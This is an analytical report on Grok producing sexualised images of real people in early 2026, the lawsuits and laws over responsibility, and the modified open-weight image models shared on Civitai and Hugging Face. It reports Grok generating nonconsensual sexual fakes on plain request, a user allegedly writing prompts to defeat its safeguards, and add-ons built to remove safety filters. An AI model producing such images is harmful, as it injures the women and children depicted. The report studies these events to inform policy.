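The first response came from Grok's own account, which had posted by 3 January that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). A chatbot wrote that sentence, so it is weak evidence of what xAI's engineers knew or were doing. On the same day Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, but this warning did not change the tool.

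X announced two restrictions after that:

- **8 to 9 January.** Only paying subscribers could now make or edit pictures through Grok's account on X. The separate Grok app remained free to use, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).
- **14 to 15 January.** X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. Where the law forbids such pictures, X also blocked users from generating them from scratch.

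Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok altogether on 12 January, between the two announcements.

The first restriction was a very crude filter. AI Forensics had published Bouchaud's report, and its follow-up, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them after it. If subscribers and other users had been asking for the same kinds of picture, the rule stopped 78% of both the sexualised images and the harmless ones. A useful filter stops a much larger share of the sexualised images than of the harmless ones. According to DW, xAI's reason was to prevent anonymous users from abusing the tool, and paying does leave a trace that might deter some people. Critics such as AI Forensics saw the restriction as a way to make money from the feature instead of removing it.

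Something more selective must also have happened, because the mix of pictures changed. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in about half of Grok's images at New Year and in fewer than 10% by 13 to 14 January. X announced its technical measures only as that second period ended, but xAI may have switched some of them on earlier. Subscribers may also have wanted different pictures than other users did, or the craze may have been passing.

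Fewer users and a smaller sexualised share would together have greatly reduced the number of sexualised images. At the height of the surge, Grok's account published about 490,000 images a day, of which some 260,000 would have shown people in minimal attire at Bouchaud's rate. If subscribers had carried on as before and nobody else could take part, the account would have published about 108,000 images a day. At the smaller share, fewer than 11,000 of those would have shown people in minimal attire, a fall of about 96%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published a daily count of sexualised images for the middle of January.

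The best later figures come from Fontana and colleagues, who sampled about two million public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March. Grok had made a picture in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had made one. A person reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

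The 65% and 3% figures are not directly comparable because the two studies counted different things. CCDH counted any picture of someone in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request to sexualise a real person. Fontana's team say they cannot tell whether the problem grew or shrank. Their 3% figure could also be too low, since users or X may have deleted some of the worst pictures before anyone could check them. If all 1,436 irretrievable conversations had contained such images, the share would be 5.8%.

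Even so, 3% is high for a product that had supposedly stopped making these pictures. The cases appeared throughout the five weeks, and on one day the share rose slightly above 6%. Nearly a quarter of the people depicted seemed to be private individuals, although the model that assigned these roles was right only about half the time.

### Where the restrictions fell short

Most of the restrictions applied only to Grok on X. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that Grok's app and website still let people make sexual content in private. AI Forensics examined 2,000 users' conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Some pictures seemed to show minors, and the organisation reported those to the French authorities. It did not say how it had chosen the conversations, so they can't show what share of all private use was sexual, but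 they do show that a much more permissive version of Grok remained available while X was tightening the public one.

The public version also had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now mostly ignored requests for the type of clothing X had named in its announcement, but still made other pictures like those that had caused the outcry. OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) records that Reuters found much the same in February.

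A stricter filter would have inconvenienced ordinary users very little at New Year. If half of all requests are harmful, a filter that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones blocks about one harmless request for every hundred harmful ones. Some of the swimwear pictures were surely innocent, so the true share was lower than half, but the conclusion would hold at a third or a quarter. By March, when the harmful share was 3%, the same filter would have blocked about one harmless request for every three harmful ones, which still seems acceptable when the harm is a sexual fake of a real person.

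A ban on sexualising real people also stops users from editing pictures of themselves in this way. Users claimed to be the person depicted in 57 requests, less than 4% of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, and the researchers could not verify those claims.

### The user as the maker

xAI holds that the person who writes the prompt is responsible for the image. Musk put it most plainly on 14 January, in a post that Datta (2026), in *Wyoming Woman Joins Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s xAI*, reproduces: Grok "does not spontaneously generate images, it does so only according to user requests". He added that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. xAI's terms of service likewise say that users own and are responsible for what Grok produces for them.

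In July 2026 xAI took this position to court by suing a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. It accused him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse images in breach of its terms. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that no AI company appears to have sued one of its users over generated material before. xAI claims he designed his prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. It also says the images caused it "significant legal risk and reputational damage", according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026).

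In August, xAI filed a second suit, against an Arkansas photographer whom police had arrested in June. He is accused of using Grok to turn photographs of his clients' children into sexual images. xAI argues that he bears full legal responsibility for the results, according to gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026). A month before xAI sued, Potts Law Firm (2026) had sued the company on behalf of a family whose child was allegedly depicted in images from what appears to be the same case, so two courts may hear conflicting claims about who made the images.

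Musk's description of the events is largely correct. Almost nothing in the January counts suggests a malfunction like Copilot Designer's, which put sexualised women in pictures of car accidents. Users chose the person and the photograph, and only they could know whether that person had agreed. Holding users responsible could also have a practical effect, because a few people made a large share of the images. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, 839 users produced all 1,526 cases, and the nine most active produced a fifth of them. xAI says that between the start of 2026 and July it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

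But such penalties come after the picture exists, and on X that meant after other people could see it. Musk's comparison with uploading also leaves out who makes the picture. An uploader already has the illegal picture, whereas someone who asks Grok for one has only an ordinary photograph and a sentence. xAI's software then makes the picture and publishes it from xAI's own account.

The South Carolina man may have defeated Grok's safeguards, as claimed, and if so, xAI has a stronger case against him. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports xAI's statement that Grok refused some of his prompts. But defeated safeguards can't explain the surge of images at New Year, because AI Forensics found that Grok made those in response to simple requests, without users having to get round any safeguards.

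xAI's terms of service have a narrower reach than its argument. They are a contract with users, and a woman whose photograph somebody else alters has not asked Grok for anything. In a suit in San Jose, according to KQED, xAI has asked the court to halt the case on the strength of those terms. The plaintiffs' lawyers reply that xAI has not shown that their clients agreed to them. Even if xAI wins this dispute, it will have settled which rules govern a lawsuit between the company and an account holder, and not who made the picture.

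### The company as the maker

The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, both Democrats, take the opposite view. On 23 November 2026 they filed separate suits against several of Musk's companies. They argue that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). They also allege that xAI built "spicy mode" to produce nudity (Associated Press, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). They accuse the companies of misleading users about safety, and are seeking money and court orders (Free Press Journal, *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies*, 2026). The courts have not yet ruled on these claims.

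Private plaintiffs had made similar arguments since January. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports that a class action filed that month accuses xAI of choosing to "capitalize on the internet's seemingly insatiable appetite" for humiliating images. The plaintiffs thus accept xAI's point about demand and treat it as a reason for blame, since a company that knows what people will ask for can prepare. In another case, three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March after someone allegedly used xAI's technology to make sexual images from their photographs, and a woman from Wyoming later joined them. Michigan Public (2026) reports that these plaintiffs want better safeguards as well as compensation, and that they accuse the company, renamed SpaceXAI in July, of failing to report abuse images adequately.

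To succeed in their argument about missing protections, the states would have to show that better ones existed and that xAI could have used them. The first looks easy to show, because image generators had come with sexual-content filters since 2022, and by March 2025 OpenAI had added a classifier that recognised children in uploaded photographs so that ChatGPT would refuse to edit them. Bouchaud also found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among Grok's images, and judged some of the prompts explicit enough to show that Grok's prompt filter was inadequate.

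xAI can hardly say that nobody could have foreseen the problem either. AI Forensics points out that the company had signed the safety chapter of a voluntary European code, which commits it to identifying risks that include child abuse images and intimate images made without consent.

The strongest evidence that xAI could have done more is that in January, within about two weeks of the surge, X had restricted the feature and the share of people shown in minimal attire had fallen sharply. The company gave no reason why it could not have launched the feature with those limits in December.

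The states suggest that known protections would have prevented the harm, which may be the weaker part of their case. Those protections would have prevented much of it, but every filter tested in recent years lets something through, and Grok was still producing sexualised images of real people in March. A user who tried many times might have succeeded against a well-protected service too. The states' argument is therefore more convincing for the millions of images that plain requests produced than for a single image that someone worked hard to get.

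### Same public, different supply?

Demand and supply enter the total in a simple way. If a service receives $R$ requests for sexualised pictures of real people and fulfils a share $c$ of them, the number of pictures is

$$N = R\,c$$

If two services each receive a million such requests, one that fulfils 90% makes 900,000 pictures and one that fulfils 2% makes 20,000, even though their users want the same thing. xAI's account explains why $R$ is above zero but does not explain $c$, which the company largely controls.

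The company also influences $R$, because people ask more often when they expect to succeed, when asking is free and when they see others doing it. The number of images Grok produced rose fourteenfold after the network's owner posted one of himself in a bikini. Many of the people who joined in might never have looked for a specialised undressing app.

Comparing Grok properly with its rivals would require both numbers for each of them, and they are missing. The January counts all cover only pictures that Grok made, not requests it refused. Fontana and colleagues also started from conversations that contained a picture, so their 3% is not the share of sexual requests that Grok fulfilled. They asked X for data in late 2025 under a European law that gives researchers access to public data on large platforms, but X declined.

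Outsiders know even less about ChatGPT and Gemini, because people mostly use them in private. This may partly explain why they draw fewer complaints. Nobody counts a fake that someone makes in a private chat and never publishes, and when someone posts one elsewhere, viewers may not be able to tell which tool made it.

Published test results for other services can't be compared directly with CCDH's 65%, which is a share of everything Grok published. When OpenAI tested its September 2026 models with hostile sexual prompts, between 0.5% and 1% of the prompts would have led to the user seeing a forbidden picture. Yang and colleagues' tests of picture editing are somewhat more comparable. Google's and OpenAI's models refused 87% and 82% of instructions with unsafe intent, but these covered many kinds of unsafe edit besides sexual ones, so we don't know how either model would have handled the requests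 that Grok received.

Even a low rate of nonconsensual sexual images can produce a large number of them. People now make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's generators. At that volume, one such image in about 2,100 would match Grok's three million in 11 days. Nothing suggests that the rate is that high, but OpenAI has published no figure that rules it out.

According to Datta, the Wyoming woman's complaint says her stepfather used Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. The complaint alleges this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

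Comparing Grok's output over time is more informative. X had much the same users on 14 January as on 1 January, but the share of pictures showing people in minimal attire had fallen from half to less than a tenth. Some of that fall could be because users made fewer requests as the craze passed, or because of the bad publicity or fear of prosecution. The most obvious causes are still the company's decisions to exclude non-paying users and add new technical limits.

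Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, as Conger and colleagues note. Grok published at least forty times as many sexualised images of women in nine days, though the numbers are only roughly comparable because videos take more work than pictures. Demand for sexual fakes had existed for years and is unlikely to have grown that much since 2023, but now a large social network was offering to meet it instantly, in public and at first for free.

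### Whom the laws bind

Lawmakers have not settled on either account of responsibility. Some laws bind the person who asks for a picture, some the company that makes the tool, and some the site that spreads the result:

| Law | Whom it binds | What it forbids or requires |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act (2025) | users and hosting sites | users may not publish intimate images without consent, and sites must remove them on request |
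| Minnesota's ban on "nudification" (2026) | providers of tools | websites and apps may not offer undressing technology |
| UK offence | users | nobody may create an intimate fake without consent |
| EU Digital Services Act | very large platforms | platforms must assess and reduce risks from their design and use |
| EU directive on violence against women | users | countries must criminalise making and widely sharing sexual fakes |
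| EU ban, in force since 2 December 2026 | providers and users | nobody may market or deliberately use AI to make such images |

Laws about publishing are hard to apply to Grok because the American federal act and the European directive both assume that a person makes an image and then shares it. On X, the user only requested the image and Grok's account posted it, so xAI and the user could each argue that the other was responsible for publishing it. AI Forensics also objects to the directive's requirement that an image be shared widely, because a fake can do harm before it reaches a large audience.

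Britain's offence avoids this difficulty by covering the creation of such pictures. Although the law is aimed at users, TechSpot reports that X blocked the generation of these pictures in the UK to comply with it, and that people who tried now got a refusal. The media regulator Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation of X.

The Digital Services Act also treats a platform mainly as a place where other people's content appears. It does require X to address the risks of building Grok into its network, and the European Commission opened an investigation on that basis in early 2026. But in January the Act did not cover Grok's separate app and website, according to AI Forensics, and those had the most explicit pictures.

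Minnesota went furthest in targeting the tool itself. ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) describes the state's ban as the first in the United States. xAI sued the state in July. *Elon Musk's Grok sues Minnesota for right to keep 'nudifying' images* (Olds, 2026), an unsympathetic analysis, presents the company as a self-declared defender of free speech. The free speech objection deserves an answer, because a badly drafted ban could reach medical illustration or satire. But it fits poorly with xAI's other argument, that the images are the users' speech and the users' responsibility. If they are, a law that stops a company from offering one tool still leaves users free to say what they like by other means.

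Laws against users may not be enough. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums where people make such fakes, which found that a new American regulation did not suppress the activity. A company with a large public service is easier to find than anonymous users, and the new European ban reflects this by binding providers as well as users.

The ban's definition of a forbidden image is much narrower than the ones CCDH and AI Forensics used for their January counts. For adults, it covers only intimate parts and explicit sexual activity, while the two groups also counted people in bikinis and underwear. Many of the three million images would probably have been legal under the ban, including many of those that caused the outcry.

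## Open-weight models and the market for modified versions

X could restrict Grok within about two weeks because every picture passed through the company's own computers. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control once people download it. Users can then run the model without its filters, which doesn't make the pictures worse, and share altered versions.

In *Monet* (unrelated to the image collection of the same name), Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for image generators advertised for purposes that at least one site's rules forbid or restrict. They counted 23,947 by the end of May 2026, including copies of the same model on different sites. About three-quarters offered sexual content, 38% copied protected characters or other intellectual property, and 4% offered violence.

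Only 1,141 of these were complete models, and 45 of those included Stable Diffusion's safety checker. The checker was absent from most of the models where it would have had the most images to block. It is probably more common among ordinary models, since someone who modifies a model to draw nudes has an obvious reason to omit a nudity filter.

### Small files that change a large model

The other 22,806 were add-on files, most often called LoRAs, after low-rank adaptation, the technique that produces them. An add-on contains a small correction to the weights of a much larger model. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, the corrected table is

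$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow table, $A$ is a short, wide one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. With $B$ 16 columns wide and $A$ 16 rows high, the two contain 96,000 numbers together, about 1% as many.

Add-ons this small work because the model can already draw faces, rooms and clothes, so the add-on only has to supply one particular face, drawing style or sexual theme. Someone can make one with a fairly small set of pictures and a good home computer. People can also combine add-ons, so someone may use a face add-on to make sexual pictures even if its maker never intended that.

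Even harmless further training can weaken safeguards inside the weights, and an add-on may aim directly at what the developer removed.

To test how much these modifications add, Wang and colleagues gave 34 harmful prompts to 170 of the modified models and to the 18 unmodified models behind them. An AI judge rated the harmfulness of each picture from 1 to 5. The unmodified models averaged 3.07, and the modified ones averaged 3.42 on the subjects they were made for. The original models could evidently already draw much of this kind of content, so the modifications' main attraction may be that they reliably produce a specific person or theme.

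### What people shared on Civitai

Civitai, founded in 2022, became the main site for sharing such files and the pictures people make with them. By November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that, up to December 2024, creators had tagged 34,439 models on the site "Celebrity", and that these had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. At least one depicted somebody with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

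To see who was targeted, the researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 modified versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX from Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models of all kinds. About 2,080 of these imitated an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women. The researchers found no sign that any of them had consented.

The study is less clear about how many of the models were for sexual pictures. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai's rules at the time forbade suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly forbid the models themselves, so creators had good reason to keep explicit words out of their descriptions. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any pictures. Download counts don't resolve the question either, because someone who downloads a model may never use it or may make thousands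 of pictures with it.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached a similar count with a different method. They collected records of 40.6 million pictures and 231,252 models from Civitai, and found that the site had flagged 33,804 add-ons, about 15% of the models, as depicting a real person. They also used the site's ratings to class pictures as "not safe for work", and found that the share of newly posted pictures in this class rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

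That figure includes everything Wagner and Cetinic found above the site's mildest rating, not only pornography. The next level up covers revealing clothes and light gore. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, said that less than 20% of the site's content was rated PG-13 or above, which is the same dividing line. The two figures cannot both describe the same pictures, but Maier may have been counting something other than posted pictures, such as models.

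Popular modified models can also produce nudity that nobody requested. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded complete models the prompts "woman" and "man", with the same settings and starting noise. Most of the women in the images were nude, while many of the men wore professional clothes. The test was tiny, but it suggests that an illustrator who downloads a popular model for its style may get nudes by default.

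One source of the problem may be the software that writes captions for training pictures. Many creators use programs that learned their vocabulary from an anime site full of sexual terms. The researchers could read the training captions of some popular models, and about half of those models had at least one sexual tag. A creator who wants only a drawing style could include sexual associations without noticing.

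### What people paid for

Civitai also let users offer a reward, called a bounty, to whoever made the model or picture they wanted. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They used the site's ratings of the example pictures and had a language model sort the milder requests by subject. Almost 62% of the requests were for add-ons, which the buyer could use again.

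Ghosh and colleagues classed 48% of all requests as adult content. The weekly share passed 50% by September 2024 and kept rising. Their threshold for adult content, an R rating, was higher than Wagner and Cetinic's, but it also covers graphic violence. They ran OpenAI's moderation tool, which separates sexual from violent content, on the 4,704 requests with at least one example picture. It flagged 23% as sexual and 15% as violent, with some requests in both groups.

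Another 30% of the requests were for fictional characters. About 7%, or 323, asked for a real person. Of these, 289 targeted a woman and 24 were explicit. Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, but some continued to appear.

The rewards were small, averaging $6.00 for adult requests and $5.30 for the others, and totaled about $27,000. Some buyers paid extra outside the system, so the true total was higher. Free downloads were still clearly a much bigger part of Civitai's activity than paid commissions, but an offer to pay is stronger evidence of demand than a free download.

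### Payment companies change the rules

Civitai changed its rules in 2025 because card payment processors objected to its content. On 23 April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It also stopped people from earning money with the likenesses of real people and made such content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. Its card payments still stopped on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. In May it also banned all models of real people, citing new laws as well as payment companies (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

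Other sites came under the same pressure. Tensor.Art temporarily restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Also in 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked card and payment companies to stop serving sellers of sexual deepfakes, as *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) recounts.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and volunteers organised to save copies. By July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* had traced more than 5,000 of them, about a tenth, to Hugging Face, under names that hid their purpose. Some of the rest must still be on people's computers, but a casual visitor to Civitai could no longer find them by searching for an actress's name.

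Two later studies give very different figures for how many models outlive their removal:

| Study | Models examined | Removed at the source but still available |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 8,318 on one archive site | 12% |
| *From Celebrities to Anyone* | models that users of the forum 4chan shared through an archive site | 63% |

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied people who wanted to make sexual fakes, and they would naturally share files that other sites had banned. Wang and colleagues studied a much wider collection, including many models that no site had removed, so their lower figure doesn't mean that deletion usually works.

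Wang and colleagues also describe a sudden migration of models from Civitai to this archive on 24 April 2025, the day after the first new rules. But the archive only lists copies of models from other sites, and a small group of accounts stored many of the files. The jump in listings could therefore come from a few people copying a large batch rather than thousands of creators leaving Civitai. The number of new models of these kinds on Civitai fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May.

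*It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that people briefly shared more of these resources on 4chan in July and August 2025, so some activity may have moved there. None of these studies measured how many sexual fakes people made before and after the ban. The ban probably deterred casual users more than committed ones, who already had the files or knew where to ask.

Hugging Face relied largely on people reporting models that broke its rules. Its executives had written that for deepfake pornography "responsibility lies with society as a whole", according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A year later, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reported that only 3% of the image-editing demonstrations it audited on the site showed any sign of an output filter. These demonstrations run online, so users cannot switch off a filter as they could with a model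 on their own computers. AI Forensics then built a prototype that automatically tests whether a demonstration will undress people, so the site would not have to wait for reports.

### How much of this is demand?

Figures from a permissive site are weak evidence of what most people want. Suppose that 100 million people use image generators and 1% of them want explicit pictures that the large services refuse to make. If that million moves to one permissive site with 250,000 other users, 80% of the site's users want explicit pictures, even though only 1% of all users do. The share on the site could also rise because more such people joined, even if nobody's taste changed. *Civiverse* (2024), an earlier study of Civitai prompts, includes a similar warning that the site's users are probably unusually skilled and that services such as DALL·E and Adobe Firefly have strict rules on explicit content.

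To observe requests more directly, AI Forensics ran its own image-editing demonstrations on Hugging Face, with nothing sexual in their descriptions. Of 1,081 requests in one week, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. People who use free, anonymous demonstrations are also a self-selected group, and some may come because other services have refused them.

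| Setting | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures posted on Civitai, December 2024 | anything above the mildest rating | 80% |
| Paid requests on Civitai, 2023 to 2025 | adult content | 48% |
| Editing demonstrations on Hugging Face, 2026 | sexual requests | 73% |
| Pictures from Grok's account on X, February to March 2026 | confirmed requests to sexualise a real person | 3% |

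Grok is the closest to a general-purpose tool here, but its figure has a much narrower definition, and X had already restricted the feature.

Older logs from general-purpose tools have a similar problem. *DiffusionDB* (2022) collected prompts and pictures from a public Stable Diffusion chat server, where a filter and human moderators had already removed some of the explicit pictures. Logs collected under such rules don't show everything people wanted to make. *Stylebreeder* (2024), which comes from another general art tool, also contains prompts that appear to ask for sexual pictures of celebrities, so such requests are not confined to permissive sites.

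Counting explicit material in these logs is also harder than it looks. The researchers behind *DiffusionDB* checked two automatic detectors by hand. Only 36% of the prompts and 32% of the pictures that the detectors flagged were really explicit. After an adjustment for how the researchers had drawn their sample, the detectors found 67% of the explicit prompts and 30% of the explicit pictures. The true share is

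$$\text{true share}=\text{flagged share}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

where precision is the proportion of flagged items that are explicit and recall is the detector's hit rate. If each detector flagged 10%, the true share would be about 5% for prompts and 10% for pictures. The picture detector's two kinds of error happen to cancel out, although it would still be wrong about most of the individual pictures it flagged.

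The Civitai studies show that many thousands of people want sexual and violent content enough to make it, share it and sometimes pay for it, but they cannot show what proportion of all users those people are. The best evidence of how common this demand is would be the share of sexual and violent requests, including refused ones, on a service as widely used as ChatGPT. OpenAI has the logs but has not published that share.

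### What developers do before release

Developers of open-weight models have to do most of their safety work before anyone downloads the files. For FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs filtered the training data, fine-tuned the model for safety and had outsiders test it. According to the company's notes on the downloadable model, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes sexual images of children, helped it filter known abuse images from the data. The testers tried text prompts alone, then prompts with one or several uploaded pictures, and the company fine-tuned the model again in response.

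These measures affect only the model as released, which an add-on can then change. This happened quickly with the previous generation, FLUX.1. Black Forest Labs released it in August 2024, and Hawkins and colleagues found that by December 44% of the new FLUX add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. The count ended before FLUX.2 was released, so it isn't evidence that the newer model's stronger measures failed. Repeating the count for FLUX.2 would test whether safer weights discourage people from making such add-ons or only make them harder to produce.

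Safety measures taken before release vary. In June 2026 AI Forensics gave nine of the most prominent image-editing models on Hugging Face one plain request each to undress an AI-generated person, and seven did. One request per model is too few to rank them, but safeguards that stop a plain request would at least prevent the easiest kind of abuse.

The Internet Watch Foundation's totals show why developers concentrate on images of children. In 2023 it found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 and judged 2,978 of them criminal under British law. In 2025 it found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, compared with 13 in 2024. These totals don't separate material made with open-weight models from the rest, and part of any rise may reflect better detection.

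Sites that share models can also help. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for such images, and Hawkins and colleagues found none on the site that were meant to depict children realistically. But Wang and colleagues, who also included models for drawn characters, classed 1,105 models across the eight sites as offering sexual depictions of minors. Their classifier made mistakes, but probably too few to account for most of that number.

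### The case for open models

People who defend open models value them in large part because users can remove the filter. They see no reason why an author of erotic comics should need a technology company's approval, since drawing naked adults who don't exist is legal in many countries. A hospital may want realistic pictures of wounds or breast examinations for teaching, without sending patients' photographs to an outside service. If it runs a downloaded model, its own staff can decide which filters to use.

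Artists value the ability to modify a model at least as much as freedom from filters. Half of the models on Civitai carried the tag "character" and a third the tag "anime". About six of the 30 most downloaded add-ons were plainly sexual, judging by their names and tags. Most of the others improved details, hands or lighting, or added a style such as ink painting.

Researchers also depend on open models. Yousaf and colleagues had to compare Stable Diffusion's text encoder before and after a safeguard changed it to discover that the safeguard had spoiled pictures of food. Most published work on concept erasure would have been impossible with a model available only through a company's website. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) lists the loss of commercial safeguards as a risk of open models, but researchers need the same access to test whether those safeguards work.

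Defenders can also cite the events of 2025 as an example of what they fear. A few payment companies pushed websites into banning legal fetishes along with sexual fakes of real people, and Tensor.Art restricted pornographic models whether or not they depicted anyone real. Users had no say in these rules and often no way to appeal, but someone with a downloaded model could carry on working.

This defence is strongest for general-purpose models and for pictures of imaginary adults. It is much weaker for an add-on that generates images of one private woman, because her objection has nothing to do with a company's taste, and people can still use the file after she discovers it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites should require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person. This would not affect most artistic and medical uses, and people could still share models of themselves.

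Such a rule would also hinder political satire. Vladimir Putin, for example, is unlikely to consent to being satirized, and two of the models that Civitai deleted depicted him. A site could make an exception for politicians, but it could not stop people from using those models for sexual pictures once they had downloaded the files. Consent is also hard to verify. Ghosh and colleagues found three people who said they wanted models of themselves and one who said the woman in his example pictures was his wife, and Civitai had no procedure for checking these claims.
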